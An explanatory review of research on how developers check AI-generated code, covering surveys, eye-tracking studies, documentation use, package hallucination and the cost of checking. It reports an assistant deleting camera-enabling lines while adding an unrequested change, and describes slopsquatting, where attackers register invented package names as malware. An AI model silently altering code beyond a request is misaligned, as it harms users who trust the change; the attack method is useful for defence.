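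Jiang and colleagues propose using their network to hide suggestions that a developer would probably reject, which would reduce interruptions and raise the acceptance rate. But the network learns from what developers accepted, whether or not the code was correct, so it would hide very few suggestions from someone who accepts nearly all of them.

DORA reports that Google developers who frequently accepted suggestions submitted more changes and spent less time looking for information, even after accounting for job level, tenure and programming language. It describes these developers as trusting AI more. The logs don't show whether they spent less time looking because the assistant had already given them what they needed or because they accepted code without looking up things they should have checked.

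### Which cues track correctness?

A cue is useful to the extent that right suggestions have it more often than wrong ones. Take again an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that 95% of its right suggestions and 85% of its wrong ones are easy to read. Readability should then raise a developer's confidence in a suggestion only from 80% to 82%. If 60% of right suggestions but only 5% of wrong ones match code she had already worked out, a match should raise her confidence from 80% to 98%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cues is probably real. Language models learn to write code that resembles what people write, so their wrong suggestions tend to have sensible names and a tidy structure too.

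Code that is easy to understand is still useful, because a developer who can follow it has a chance of spotting an error. But she is mistaken if she treats ease of reading as evidence that the code is right. As Emily's chart shows, agreement among several suggestions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from the same model and can share a mistake.

Length is a better guide to whether a suggestion is right. If each line had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a single line would be right 98% of the time but a 20-line suggestion only 67% of the time. Longer code is also harder to compare with what the developer expected, so developers are reasonable to be wary of long suggestions. A coding agent's change across many files is much longer, but in the surveys they reviewed, Vukovic and colleagues found a "notable absence" of research on how people experience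 agents.

A tool's track record can be good evidence if it covers the same kind of task. One developer told Wang and colleagues that after seeing Copilot do something ten times, they were "pretty sure" it would do it the eleventh time. Ten successes rule out a very unreliable tool, but a tool that fails 10% of the time will still succeed ten times in a row about a third of the time. The record may also become a poor guide when the model behind the tool changes, which can happen without the developer noticing.

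## Which checks do developers run, and how often do they open the documentation?

The fullest count of the checks people run on AI-generated code comes from scientists who write their own programs, whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent research task for which they had used an AI tool and explained how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 had enough detail to analyse, and the researchers noted every check mentioned in them.

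| Check | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Checked a reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
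| Worked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Asked another AI | 2 | 0.4% |

About half of the respondents (49.2%) named a single check, 34.8% named two, and 8.9% named three or more. The other 7% named none that the researchers could classify. Some of them skipped the question or answered it vaguely, so they may still have checked the code.

The figure for running the code is too low because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote. Someone who said a chart looked right was counted as inspecting a plot but not as running the code, even though they had to run it to see the chart. The researchers also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant automated tests, so the first row may include a few people who used a test suite.

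Even allowing for that, few people mentioned tests or colleagues. In the same survey, 28.7% of these respondents said they regularly use unit tests and 33.6% said they regularly use code review, so most of the people who use these methods didn't report using them for the task they described. Many of the tasks were probably too small, since few people would write a test for something like the font size on a chart.

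O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same AI to explain it bring in no outside evidence. A reference, a known result, a hand calculation or a colleague adds evidence that is at least partly independent. The rows for these four sources add up to 99, and some people may appear in more than one, so at most one respondent in five reported an independent check of this kind.

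### The check depends on the task

Whether that is too few depends on what the code was for. If the task was to give each bar in a chart a different colour, looking at the chart is enough to check the code. Of the 100 people who had used AI to make or change a chart, 56 judged the result by looking at it.

Running the code gives weaker evidence in debugging. Of the 88 people who had asked AI to fix an error, 57 ran the code afterwards, and 31 mentioned no other check. Even if the code runs without an error, the fix may have changed something else, such as which rows of data the program keeps.

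In other kinds of work, a smaller share of people relied only on running the code: 35% for debugging, 21% for preparing data, 13% for statistical analysis and 12% for mathematical and scientific computing. A faulty merge of two tables often produces a table that looks fine, so one respondent first ran the code on two small files for which the right answer was obvious. Another tried a statistical method on a small dataset with a known result. Respondents doing mathematical work compared the output with textbook examples or with earlier versions of their own programs.

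Developers put more effort into checking where the output revealed less, which is roughly what sensible checking would look like. O'Brien and colleagues didn't know which code was correct, so they can't say whether that effort was sufficient.

### Confidence and checking

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate what the tool produced. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable sign that people who reported more checks were more confident in their evaluation. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Confidence in one's evaluation also wasn't reliably linked to any of the five most common checks.

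It was more strongly correlated with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). Both correlations are modest. Confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were unrelated (0.02), so the correlations don't just come from confident people giving high ratings to everything.

One explanation is that there is a link, but short written answers record what people did too crudely to show it. The other is that trust partly takes the place of verification. A researcher who thinks highly of ChatGPT may feel as sure of its code after a quick run as after an hour of testing. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, how certain developers feel is a poor guide to how much checking they have done.

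Experience didn't affect which checks respondents reported, but those with more years of programming were more confident in themselves. Confidence in the tool was about the same at every level of experience. As a result, respondents with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to rate themselves higher. All respondents described a task for which they had chosen to use AI, so the survey missed the tasks they didn't trust it with. This may be why confidence in the tool varied so little.

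### What observers see

Watching people work reveals small steps that they take without thinking and leave out when they describe a task from memory. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, most of them students, three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and repair the faults, while an eye tracker and an editor log recorded what they did.

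Participants ran the code about 7.5 times per project on average. They used a debugger, which pauses a program so that its user can step through it, only 2.4 times, and jumped 1.8 times to the place where a piece of code was defined or used. One of their most common patterns was looking back and forth between the code and the comment that had prompted Copilot, apparently to compare the request with Copilot's code. In O'Brien's list, all of this would come under "ran the code" and "read the code".

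Developers usually read AI-generated code before running it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), participants started with anything from a glance to a thorough reading, then tried out some of the suggestions and looked at the values the program produced. The balance between reading and running changed with the task. On one task, participants cared about the algorithm and style of the code and spent a median of 32% of their time looking at the suggestions. On another, which used the data library pandas, the median was 17%, and one participant said he had mostly watched the values instead. The editor in this study displayed those values beside the code, which made running it unusually easy.

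Barke and colleagues observed the use of static analysis, which is missing from O'Brien's list of checks. These tools look for errors in code without running it, for instance by checking that a function receives the type of data it expects. One participant never ran his Rust code, even though the task was designed to encourage testing, because a tool in his editor reported type errors as he worked. Scientists may have less of this help, since most of O'Brien's respondents wrote Python or R, which catch fewer errors before a program runs. They may also not think of an automatic warning as a check they ran.

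Data analysts can check both the steps the AI took and the data that came out. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people at a large software company judge analyses written by an AI. In 41 of 52 attempts, participants began with the steps, reading the AI's explanation or its code. Once something looked wrong, they often turned to the data. For example, one participant noticed that the AI had left "Nivea Men" out of a list of Nivea products and filtered the original table to see what was missing.

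O'Brien and colleagues summarise this as a shift from procedure to data once something looks wrong, though it was only a tendency. Participants noticed a problem without immediately settling it 31 times. In 17 of these cases they then examined mainly the data, and in 13 of those 17 they had been examining mainly the procedure before.

Looking at both the data and the code doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. In one task, the AI had to count the items that customers ordered in November and then returned. It answered five, the number of units, but the correct answer was two, the number of different products. One participant looked through the original data, but also used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. He ended up making the same mistake as the AI, saw that its result matched what he expected, and declared the analysis correct, even though he had done several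 of the checks in O'Brien's table.

Tang's and Gu's teams both told participants to look for mistakes, so their results show how people check code when asked to, but not how often they would check it during normal work.

### Does it matter that AI wrote the code?

Tang and colleagues told half their participants that Copilot had written the code. This group repaired 57.7% of the twelve faults (about seven), compared with 44.6% (about five) in the group that wasn't told. The informed participants reported putting in more effort. They also seemed to trace connections through the code more often, although that difference could easily have been due to chance. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code.

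The improvement in repairs is promising but uncertain. Each group had 14 people, and if the information had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers also compared the groups on many other measures, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested how labelling code as AI-generated affects the way developers review it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files, all written by people before GitHub Copilot was available. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the same passage with the label to some participants and without it to others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

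Participants looked at labelled code for longer, except when it was very short. They spent 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. Many also said they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues disagree, because participants' eyes jumped just as far between points as before, and shorter jumps usually mean closer reading.

That conclusion depends on how well the length of these jumps measures thoroughness. A reviewer who reads the same lines twice takes longer without making shorter jumps, and may notice something the second time. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them, so we can't tell from this study whether the extra time was useful. Seven participants did use it sensibly. The label included the prompt, and they checked the code against it as a statement of requirements, much as Tang's participants did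 with the comments.

These results matter more for colleagues who review a pull request than for the developer who used the assistant, because reviewers may not know which parts an AI wrote.

### How often do developers open the documentation?

In O'Brien's survey, 8.9% of respondents said they had checked a reference. In an earlier survey of 410 developers by Liang, Yang and Myers, *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (2023), 38% said they often evaluate generated code by consulting the documentation of the functions it uses.

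| Check | Do this often (Liang and colleagues) | Did this for one task (O'Brien and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 71% | not listed |
| Run the code | 69% | 52.8% |
| Read the code | 74% quickly, 64% in detail | 19.4% |
| Consult documentation | 38% | 8.9% |

The two surveys covered different people and tools, but much of the gap probably comes from how they asked the question. Liang and colleagues asked about each method by name, which reminds people of things they do but also makes it easy to claim good habits. O'Brien and colleagues had people think of their own answers, so respondents could easily forget a brief check. A developer who looks something up twice a week may also call that "often" while accepting hundreds of suggestions without looking anything up. The 38% and the 8.9% therefore measure different things, and neither is the share of suggestions for which someone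 opens the documentation.

Documentation ranks well behind running the code in both surveys. Liang and colleagues found that developers used the quicker methods more often, and reading documentation takes longer than pressing a button to run a program. O'Brien's category includes published papers and other people's code as well as official documentation, so the share who opened the documentation itself may be lower than 8.9%.

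Observing developers gives a better idea of when they look things up. Barke and colleagues found that participants spent more of their checking time on documentation in exploration mode, when they were often using unfamiliar functions. One accepted Copilot's suggestions for `plt.hist`, the function behind the flawed chart described earlier, and then read about its arguments without leaving the editor. Another accepted code that split a file into lines, then checked it against the official Python documentation. The participant who never ran his Rust code hovered the cursor over function names to see what each one did. A lookup like that takes seconds, so a person describing the task weeks later could easily leave it out.

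*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) reports that most of the students observed looked at the Javadoc, the reference pages for the Java code they were testing, only once, and none looked at it more than three times. They nearly always did so in the first half of the assignment, which suggests that they were finding out what the code was supposed to do rather than checking what the AI had given them.

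Few researchers have logged visits to documentation or search engines while people work with AI. In their detailed studies of checking, Tang's team didn't let participants browse the web, and Gu's team left them little need to by putting descriptions of the data and the task on the same screen as the AI's answer. To measure a reliable rate, researchers would need to record the browser as well as the code editor over ordinary working days, and have some way to tell which visits were meant to check a suggestion.

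Documentation websites can't easily supply that record. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined how nine coding agents and six AI assistant services fetch pages from a documentation site. An agent can collect in one or two requests what a person would find by clicking through several pages. Metrics such as pages per visit and time per page therefore no longer measure how much anyone has read.

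Logs of agents' work record when agents use documentation, but the developer may not have read anything. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that Claude Code read or wrote documentation in 62.6% of 380 sessions and OpenAI's Codex in 37.2% of 43. The researchers didn't observe the agents checking their results after consulting documentation. They suggest that agents may use these files as working memory, because plans and notes were prominent among them. An agent that opens its own notes hasn't compared its code with an outside source.

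"Documentation" is just as ambiguous in chat logs. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found documentation in 6.85% of messages, but this commonly meant plans and progress notes that developers had asked the AI to write. Developers also asked the AI to review code and inspect how it behaved when it ran. These checks can find real errors, but they still rely on the AI.

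Developers now use assistants for some of what they used to look up in documentation. Among Liang's regular users, 68% said that not having to go online to recall syntax was an important reason for using these tools. One of O'Brien's respondents used ChatGPT as "a shortcut to digest the documentation" for plotting commands. This saves time, and there is little risk when the mistake is a line drawn too thin on a chart. But a developer who gets both the code and a summary of the documentation from the same model has not checked the code against the documentation itself.

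### Recalled accounts, and whether researchers are typical

A written account of one recent task can show which checks came to mind and how they varied with the task, but not how carefully the developer read the code, whether the code was right, or how often they accept code without checking it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because people may have forgotten or left out checks. But they also acknowledge that some respondents may have exaggerated to appear diligent, so the counts could be too high. Respondents were probably more likely to leave out quick, habitual steps such as reading, and to exaggerate steps that sound responsible. Running the code leads the table by a wide margin, so its top ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

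Applying these figures to professional developers requires more caution. Almost all of the respondents worked or studied at American universities, 40% were student research assistants, and only 2% were research software engineers, whose job is to build software for scientists. In many companies, automated tests run whenever someone proposes a change, and a colleague has to approve the change. A scientist working alone on a script has to arrange both the tests and the review. Professionals' code is therefore probably tested and reviewed far more often than the 2.8% and 2.0% in the table, even when the person who accepted the suggestion only ran it.

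Scientists often write code to find out something they don't know, so they can't simply compare its output with a specification. But they may know from their field that a result is physically impossible, which a developer working on an unfamiliar product might miss. It's hard to say which group should consult documentation more. Professional developers may know their usual libraries better and need it less, but they maintain code for longer and have more reason to find out exactly what a function does.

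The tools have also changed since the survey. Most respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool, and few used agents that could run code and write tests themselves. O'Brien and colleagues expect people who use agents to spend less time devising checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks are suitable.

*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a study that is under way but has no findings yet. The researchers have collected 163 survey responses from Finland, including answers about which checks people use and when, and will report the full results separately. They next plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals.

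The interviewers will ask why someone prefers or avoids a check, then why that reason matters, and continue until they reach a goal or value. A developer who refuses to let AI review AI-generated code might say that it would leave her less aware of what the code does and, when asked why that matters, that she considers this awareness part of her professional integrity. Määttä and colleagues aim to build a theory from these answers rather than test a hypothesis. Their work should show whether professionals think about checking differently from scientists, but it will still rely on what people say they do.

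## What can documentation catch that running the code cannot?

Running the code, the most common check, is good at finding errors that make a program stop, but other errors let the program finish and return a believable answer. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for code to calculate the sample standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The assistant writes `np.std(x)`, a call to the Python library NumPy. It runs without a warning and returns 2.0, but the correct answer is 2.14.

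The mean of the eight numbers is 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 32. Dividing by n, the number of values, gives 32 / 8 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2.0. This formula is right if the developer only wants to describe those eight numbers. If they are a sample from a larger group, the usual formula divides by n − 1, because a sample tends to lie closer to its own mean than to the group's mean. That gives 32 / 7 = 4.57, and a standard deviation of 2.14.

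According to NumPy's reference page, `np.std` uses a divisor of N − `ddof`, where N is the number of values and `ddof` is an optional setting that defaults to zero. The developer needed `np.std(x, ddof=1)`.

Looking harder at the output wouldn't have revealed the error, since 2.0 is as plausible as 2.14. A test would catch it if the expected value came from a textbook or a hand calculation, but the test could easily expect 2.0 if the developer copied that value from the program's output or had the assistant write the test. Many other libraries divide by n − 1, as NumPy's page points out, so a developer who learned on one of those may be sure that NumPy does too.

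The error shrinks as the amount of data grows. With three repeated measurements, NumPy's default is 18% too low, while with a thousand it is only 0.05% too low. In *Which Standard Deviation?*, Downey (2024) compares the two formulas on ten numbers and gets 2.87 and 3.03. Downey calls this "pretty much the worst case" because nobody should compute a standard deviation from much smaller samples, but people do.

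### Which checks reveal which errors

The standard deviation example is a default that silently changes a result. Other common errors in AI-generated code come to light in different ways.

| Error | Running the code | A test | The developer's memory | Official documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that doesn't exist | Yes, once the program reaches that line | Yes, if the test reaches that line | Often, in a familiar library | Yes, with rare gaps |
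| Package that doesn't exist | Only while nobody has registered the name | Only while nobody has registered the name | Often, in a familiar field | Yes, from the intended project's own site |
| Deprecated call | Sometimes, through a warning | Often, through a warning | Only if it is up to date | Yes |
| Call meant for another version | Only if it fails in the installed version | Only if it fails or changes a tested result | Rarely | Yes, on the page for the installed version |
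| Unsafe default | No | Only if someone tests a malicious input | If the developer knows the risk | Often, through a warning |
| Default that changes the result | Rarely | If the expected value comes from elsewhere | If the developer knows the default | Yes |

Documentation adds least when code calls a function that doesn't exist, because Python stops with an error that names the function. But the error appears only when the program reaches that line, so a mistake in code that handles a rare failure could stay hidden for months.

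A deprecated function still works, but its maintainers advise against using it, usually because they plan to remove it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models used deprecated calls 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. Python can warn about such calls, but according to its documentation, it ignores these warnings by default unless code in the main script triggers them (a rule proposed in *PEP 565*). The same line can produce a warning when a developer tries it in a short script and none after she moves it into a module that a larger program imports.

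*When the Model Retires* (2026) examines programs that depend on AI models over the internet, where the provider chooses the date on which old calls stop working. OpenAI, for example, shut down its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. A program that used it could have passed every test on 25 August and failed on every request the next day, so only the notice would have warned the developer in advance. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that developers ignore many of the warnings they see.

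Running code can show that it needs a newer version of a library. For example, NumPy 2.0.0 introduced `correction` as another name for `ddof`, so `np.std(x, correction=1)` raises an error in earlier versions. But a call written for an older version often still runs in a newer one, so running it doesn't show whether a newer function would suit the task better.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on functions from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that had changed. The models' most common mistake was choosing a real function from the right library that wasn't the one the code needed. Many of these were familiar functions that still ran in the version the project used, so no error prompted anyone to look them up.

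Telling the models which library version to use made no measurable difference. Adding a description from the documentation, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description also made it clearer which function the code needed, so this gain is weaker evidence for documentation than it seems. The models worked without tools and, in the main tests, without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised their scores, but the gap still widened in newer library versions. Newer models had a smaller gap, so models released since the tests may do better.

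Unsafe defaults are hard to notice because the code works correctly on ordinary inputs. Until version 2.6, PyTorch's `torch.load`, which opens saved models, could by default run code hidden in the file. A developer who tested it on her own files would have seen nothing wrong. The documentation carried a warning against loading files from untrusted sources.

### Invented packages

AI-generated code sometimes uses a library that doesn't exist. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If nobody has registered the made-up name, the installation fails and the developer learns of the mistake.

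Anyone can register an unclaimed package name. An attacker can ask popular models programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in their answers and publish harmful packages under them. A developer who later receives one of those names can then install the attacker's package without an error, because a successful installation shows only that somebody has registered the name. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that installing a package can itself run code, so the damage may occur before the developer runs the generated code.

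Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then compared the package names with lists from the registries. Most of the models were released in 2023 or early 2024. The commercial models were all versions of OpenAI's GPT, and on average 5.2% of the package names they gave didn't exist. The average for open models was 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

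Invented package names are most useful to an attacker when a model repeats them, because other developers are likely to receive them too. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same sets of prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). For DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five that people can download and run themselves, it was 4.8%. The rate for leading models had hardly changed since 2024, when it was 3.6% for the best commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo.

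The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking the models which packages the code needed, while Churilov took names from install commands and import statements. The newer models may also have seen the prompts during training, which would make their rates look too low. An agent that can search a registry might do better.

Smaller models still invent far more packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, at least two of which were small enough to run on a laptop. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant information as it answers, cut this to 11.5%.

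Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months, and that at least one of the 25 hosted malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect developers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

An invented package name can spread without an attacker's help. According to the security company Aikido, its researcher Charlie Eriksen discovered in January 2026 that AI-generated instructions for agents referred to a nonexistent npm package, `react-codeshift`. The name combined two real package names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* reports that the instructions had reached 237 repositories and that agents tried to install the package every day until Eriksen registered the name himself.

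Looking up a package name in the registry is only a partial check. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names that small local models hallucinated were already taken on PyPI, either by low-quality packages or by lookalikes of real ones. The description on a registry page isn't conclusive either, because whoever uploaded the package wrote it.

The installation instructions on the intended project's own website are better evidence, provided the developer doesn't reach that site through the suspicious package. They also clear up innocent mismatches between the name in an import statement and the name to install. For example, `import yaml` requires the package `PyYAML`. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of invented package names because the models had written correct import statements for real packages.

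### Why asking the assistant again is weak evidence

A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose two checks each miss one error in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, one in five still gets through.

Asking an assistant to explain its own code may not reveal a mistake, because the explanation can repeat it. If a model wrote `np.std(x)` because it associates the call with any standard deviation, it may well explain that the line computes the sample standard deviation, when the default is the population standard deviation.

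In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), an earlier study by O'Brien, four of the 14 scientists interviewed described using the model's explanations to verify code. One accepted a function that ChatGPT had suggested because "it gave a good paragraph about it". An explanation can still help a developer notice that the code does something she didn't ask for, but only if she compares it with what she intended.

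Consulting an assistant instead of documentation has the same weakness if the assistant also writes the code. Many of the scientists had replaced search engines, forums and official documentation with their assistant. Several compared ChatGPT to Google search, and one had asked it to use a web page when it couldn't open web pages.

Models can catch some of their own errors. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real package names and names the models had invented, and asked whether each was valid. Three answered correctly more than 75% of the time, but the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. It is therefore worth asking a model, in a new conversation, whether a particular package name is valid, but a "yes" doesn't prove that the package exists.

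Asking a different model gives somewhat more independent evidence. In Spracklen's study, 81% of the invented package names came from only one model, so another model would often not have made the same mistake. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of the newer models invented. A developer who compared those models' answers would have seen them agree on a package that didn't exist. An attacker could also use these shared names to reach users of several assistants at once.

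An assistant that opens the official page and links to it brings in outside evidence that the developer can check. Many developers say they want such sources. But having the right page doesn't guarantee correct code. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models information about 270 recent changes to Python libraries. With only a short description of the change, 43% of the examples that tried to use the updated function ran. With the full documentation, 66% did.

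These were older models, including GPT-4o mini and CodeLlama, so current ones would probably do better. Prompting the models to reason first or review their own drafts raised the share of generated code that ran by about 11 percentage points, and reviewing helped more than reasoning. The models were prompted to check their code against the documentation, so the self-review drew on a source outside the model.

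### Do agents check their work against documentation?

Coding agents can open documentation themselves, but they may not check their code against it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, published in August 2026, analysed 557 sessions that developers had shared and found no case in which an agent explicitly made this check. Agents worked with documentation at least once in 56.7% of the sessions, and these 3,033 events made up 3.2% of what the agents did.

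Only 40 of the 3,033 events involved an API reference, the kind of page that gives NumPy's default. Agents much more often read or wrote instruction files and notes meant for agents. After consulting documentation, they ran a test within the next three steps 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points.

The study recorded only files in the project's own repository. NumPy's reference is on a website, so the data would not include an agent opening it in a browser, or a comparison made in the model's hidden reasoning. Agents may therefore check their code more than the study recorded.

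Agents also rarely turned to documentation when something went wrong. They consulted it first after 5.4% of 2,034 failures, while they read code after 31% and simply tried again after 20%. An error like the one in `np.std(x)` doesn't cause a failure. Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents look things up only when there is some sign of a gap in the model's knowledge, and familiar code that runs gives no such sign.

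Agents may not receive a whole page even when a developer tells them to fetch it. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* describes a test in which only two of nine agents, Aider and OpenCode, loaded a documentation page in a full browser. The other seven didn't run the page's scripts, so they would miss any text that scripts load.

### When documentation is wrong or beside the point

Documentation can be incomplete. `torch.Size`, which describes the dimensions of a block of data, had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that it didn't appear in the official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024. Before then, a developer who looked it up could have rejected correct code, thinking an assistant had invented `torch.Size`.

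A documentation page can also be accurate but describe a different version of the library from the one a project uses. Cipollone and colleagues found that many projects use library versions well behind the latest release, and a web search may lead to the newest page. The developer has to find out which version is installed before relying on the page.

Some developers can't get what they need from documentation. One scientist in O'Brien's interviews complained that the documentation for Stata, a statistics program, lacked relevant examples. Another found documentation off-putting as a beginner because it had so many unfamiliar words, and later asked ChatGPT to read it instead.

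Documentation that an agent writes for its own code may describe a mistake as the intended behaviour if the agent bases it on the finished code. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* examined pull requests by agents and found that when an agent changed code and documentation in separate steps, it changed the code first 82.5% of the time.

Even perfect documentation can't show a developer whether the code does what she wanted. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), which classified hallucinations in generated code, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common. One scientist in O'Brien's interviews asked ChatGPT to reproduce the signal processing from a published paper. The code ran, but it smoothed the data over a window twice as long as the paper specified, and a step meant to merge repeated events did nothing. The scientist didn't notice until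 the interviewer asked. He or she could have learned what the window setting meant from the smoothing function's documentation, but the correct length was in the paper.

Another scientist asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a script that collected camera data. ChatGPT also removed the lines that turned the cameras on, and the scientist found out the next day that the script had recorded nothing overnight. Comparing the new script with the old one would have revealed the missing lines.

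NumPy's page has the same limit. It shows that `np.std(x)` divides by n, but the developer has to know whether the eight numbers are a sample or the whole group.

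## Why do developers skip checks?

Most suggestions from a good assistant are right, so a developer who checks every one spends much of that time confirming correct code. Skipping some checks can be a sensible way to save time. But people also skip checks without deciding to, because their attention drifts when a tool rarely fails. Researchers have developed both explanations, which lead to different advice.

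### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the code is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the fault if there is one, L is the minutes of work lost if the fault gets through, and c is the minutes the check takes. Suppose a check takes three minutes and reveals half of all faults.

| Chance the code is wrong | Loss from a missed fault | Expected benefit of checking | Better choice |
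|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | Check |
| 4% | 60 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Skip |
| 20% | 3,000 minutes | 300 minutes | Check |
| 4% | 3,000 minutes | 60 minutes | Check |

These numbers are illustrative. Between the first two rows, the assistant's error rate falls from one in five to one in 25, and the three-minute check stops being worthwhile. In the last row, the error rate is still one in 25, but a missed fault leads to 50 hours of work, so the check saves on average 20 times as much time as it takes.

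A developer who learns to skip checks on small tasks may then skip them on a large one. The next table covers 100 hypothetical suggestions, 95 with the smaller loss and five with the larger. It adds the time spent checking to the expected losses that checking would have prevented.

| | Assistant wrong 20% of the time | Assistant wrong 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 100 | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
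| Check only the five with high stakes | 585 minutes | 129 minutes |
| Check none | 2,070 minutes | 414 minutes |

Checking every suggestion is best with the weaker assistant but wastes time with the better one. Even with the better assistant, checking nothing is worse, and five suggestions account for 300 of the 414 minutes lost. As assistants improve, developers gain more from knowing which suggestions are risky.

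In practice, all four quantities are hard to estimate. d depends on the check. Running `np.std(x)` takes seconds but is very unlikely to reveal that the default is wrong, whereas looking up the function takes longer and would reveal it. L covers only the extra loss from finding a fault later, so it is small if an automated test will catch the fault within the hour. Developers also have to act on their own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Checking also shows developers how often the tool is wrong, a benefit the formula leaves out.

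### Do people respond to costs and stakes?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the cost-benefit account with mazes. They ran five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most experiments the AI was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in a pilot study. By using mazes, the researchers could make checking harder or easier without changing how often the AI was wrong.

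When the AI gave only its answer, participants accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. This made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones, where finding a route from scratch takes much more effort. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") didn't help, presumably because following them was nearly as tiring as solving the maze.

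In one version, the route turned blue after it passed through a wall, which made the AI's mistake obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result suggests that people seldom follow advice they can see is wrong.

In another experiment, 114 participants earned one cent per correct answer for half of the mazes and 50 cents for the other half. They accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. In the last experiment, participants valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

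These results mostly fit the formula. Larger mazes raise c, a drawn route lowers it, and a bonus raises L. The results show that participants adjusted their checking in the right direction, but not that they checked the right amount. The experiments also didn't compare a fairly reliable AI with a very reliable one, so they can't show how checking changes when errors become rare.

Two differences make the results less reassuring for software. The simulated AI was wrong as often on small mazes as on large ones, but a coding assistant probably makes more mistakes on complicated code, which is also harder to check. Developers who skip the checks that take the most effort may therefore skip them where faults are most likely. The second difference is that the maze AI's wrong routes always went through a wall, whereas an assistant's explanation of its code can repeat the mistake convincingly. An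 editor that underlines a type error is more like the blue line, because it lets the developer see the fault with almost no effort.

### Automation complacency

The rival explanation comes from research on pilots and other people who supervise machines. When a machine almost never fails, its operators stop watching it closely, even if a failure would be serious. On this account, they skip checks because their attention has moved elsewhere, not because they decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

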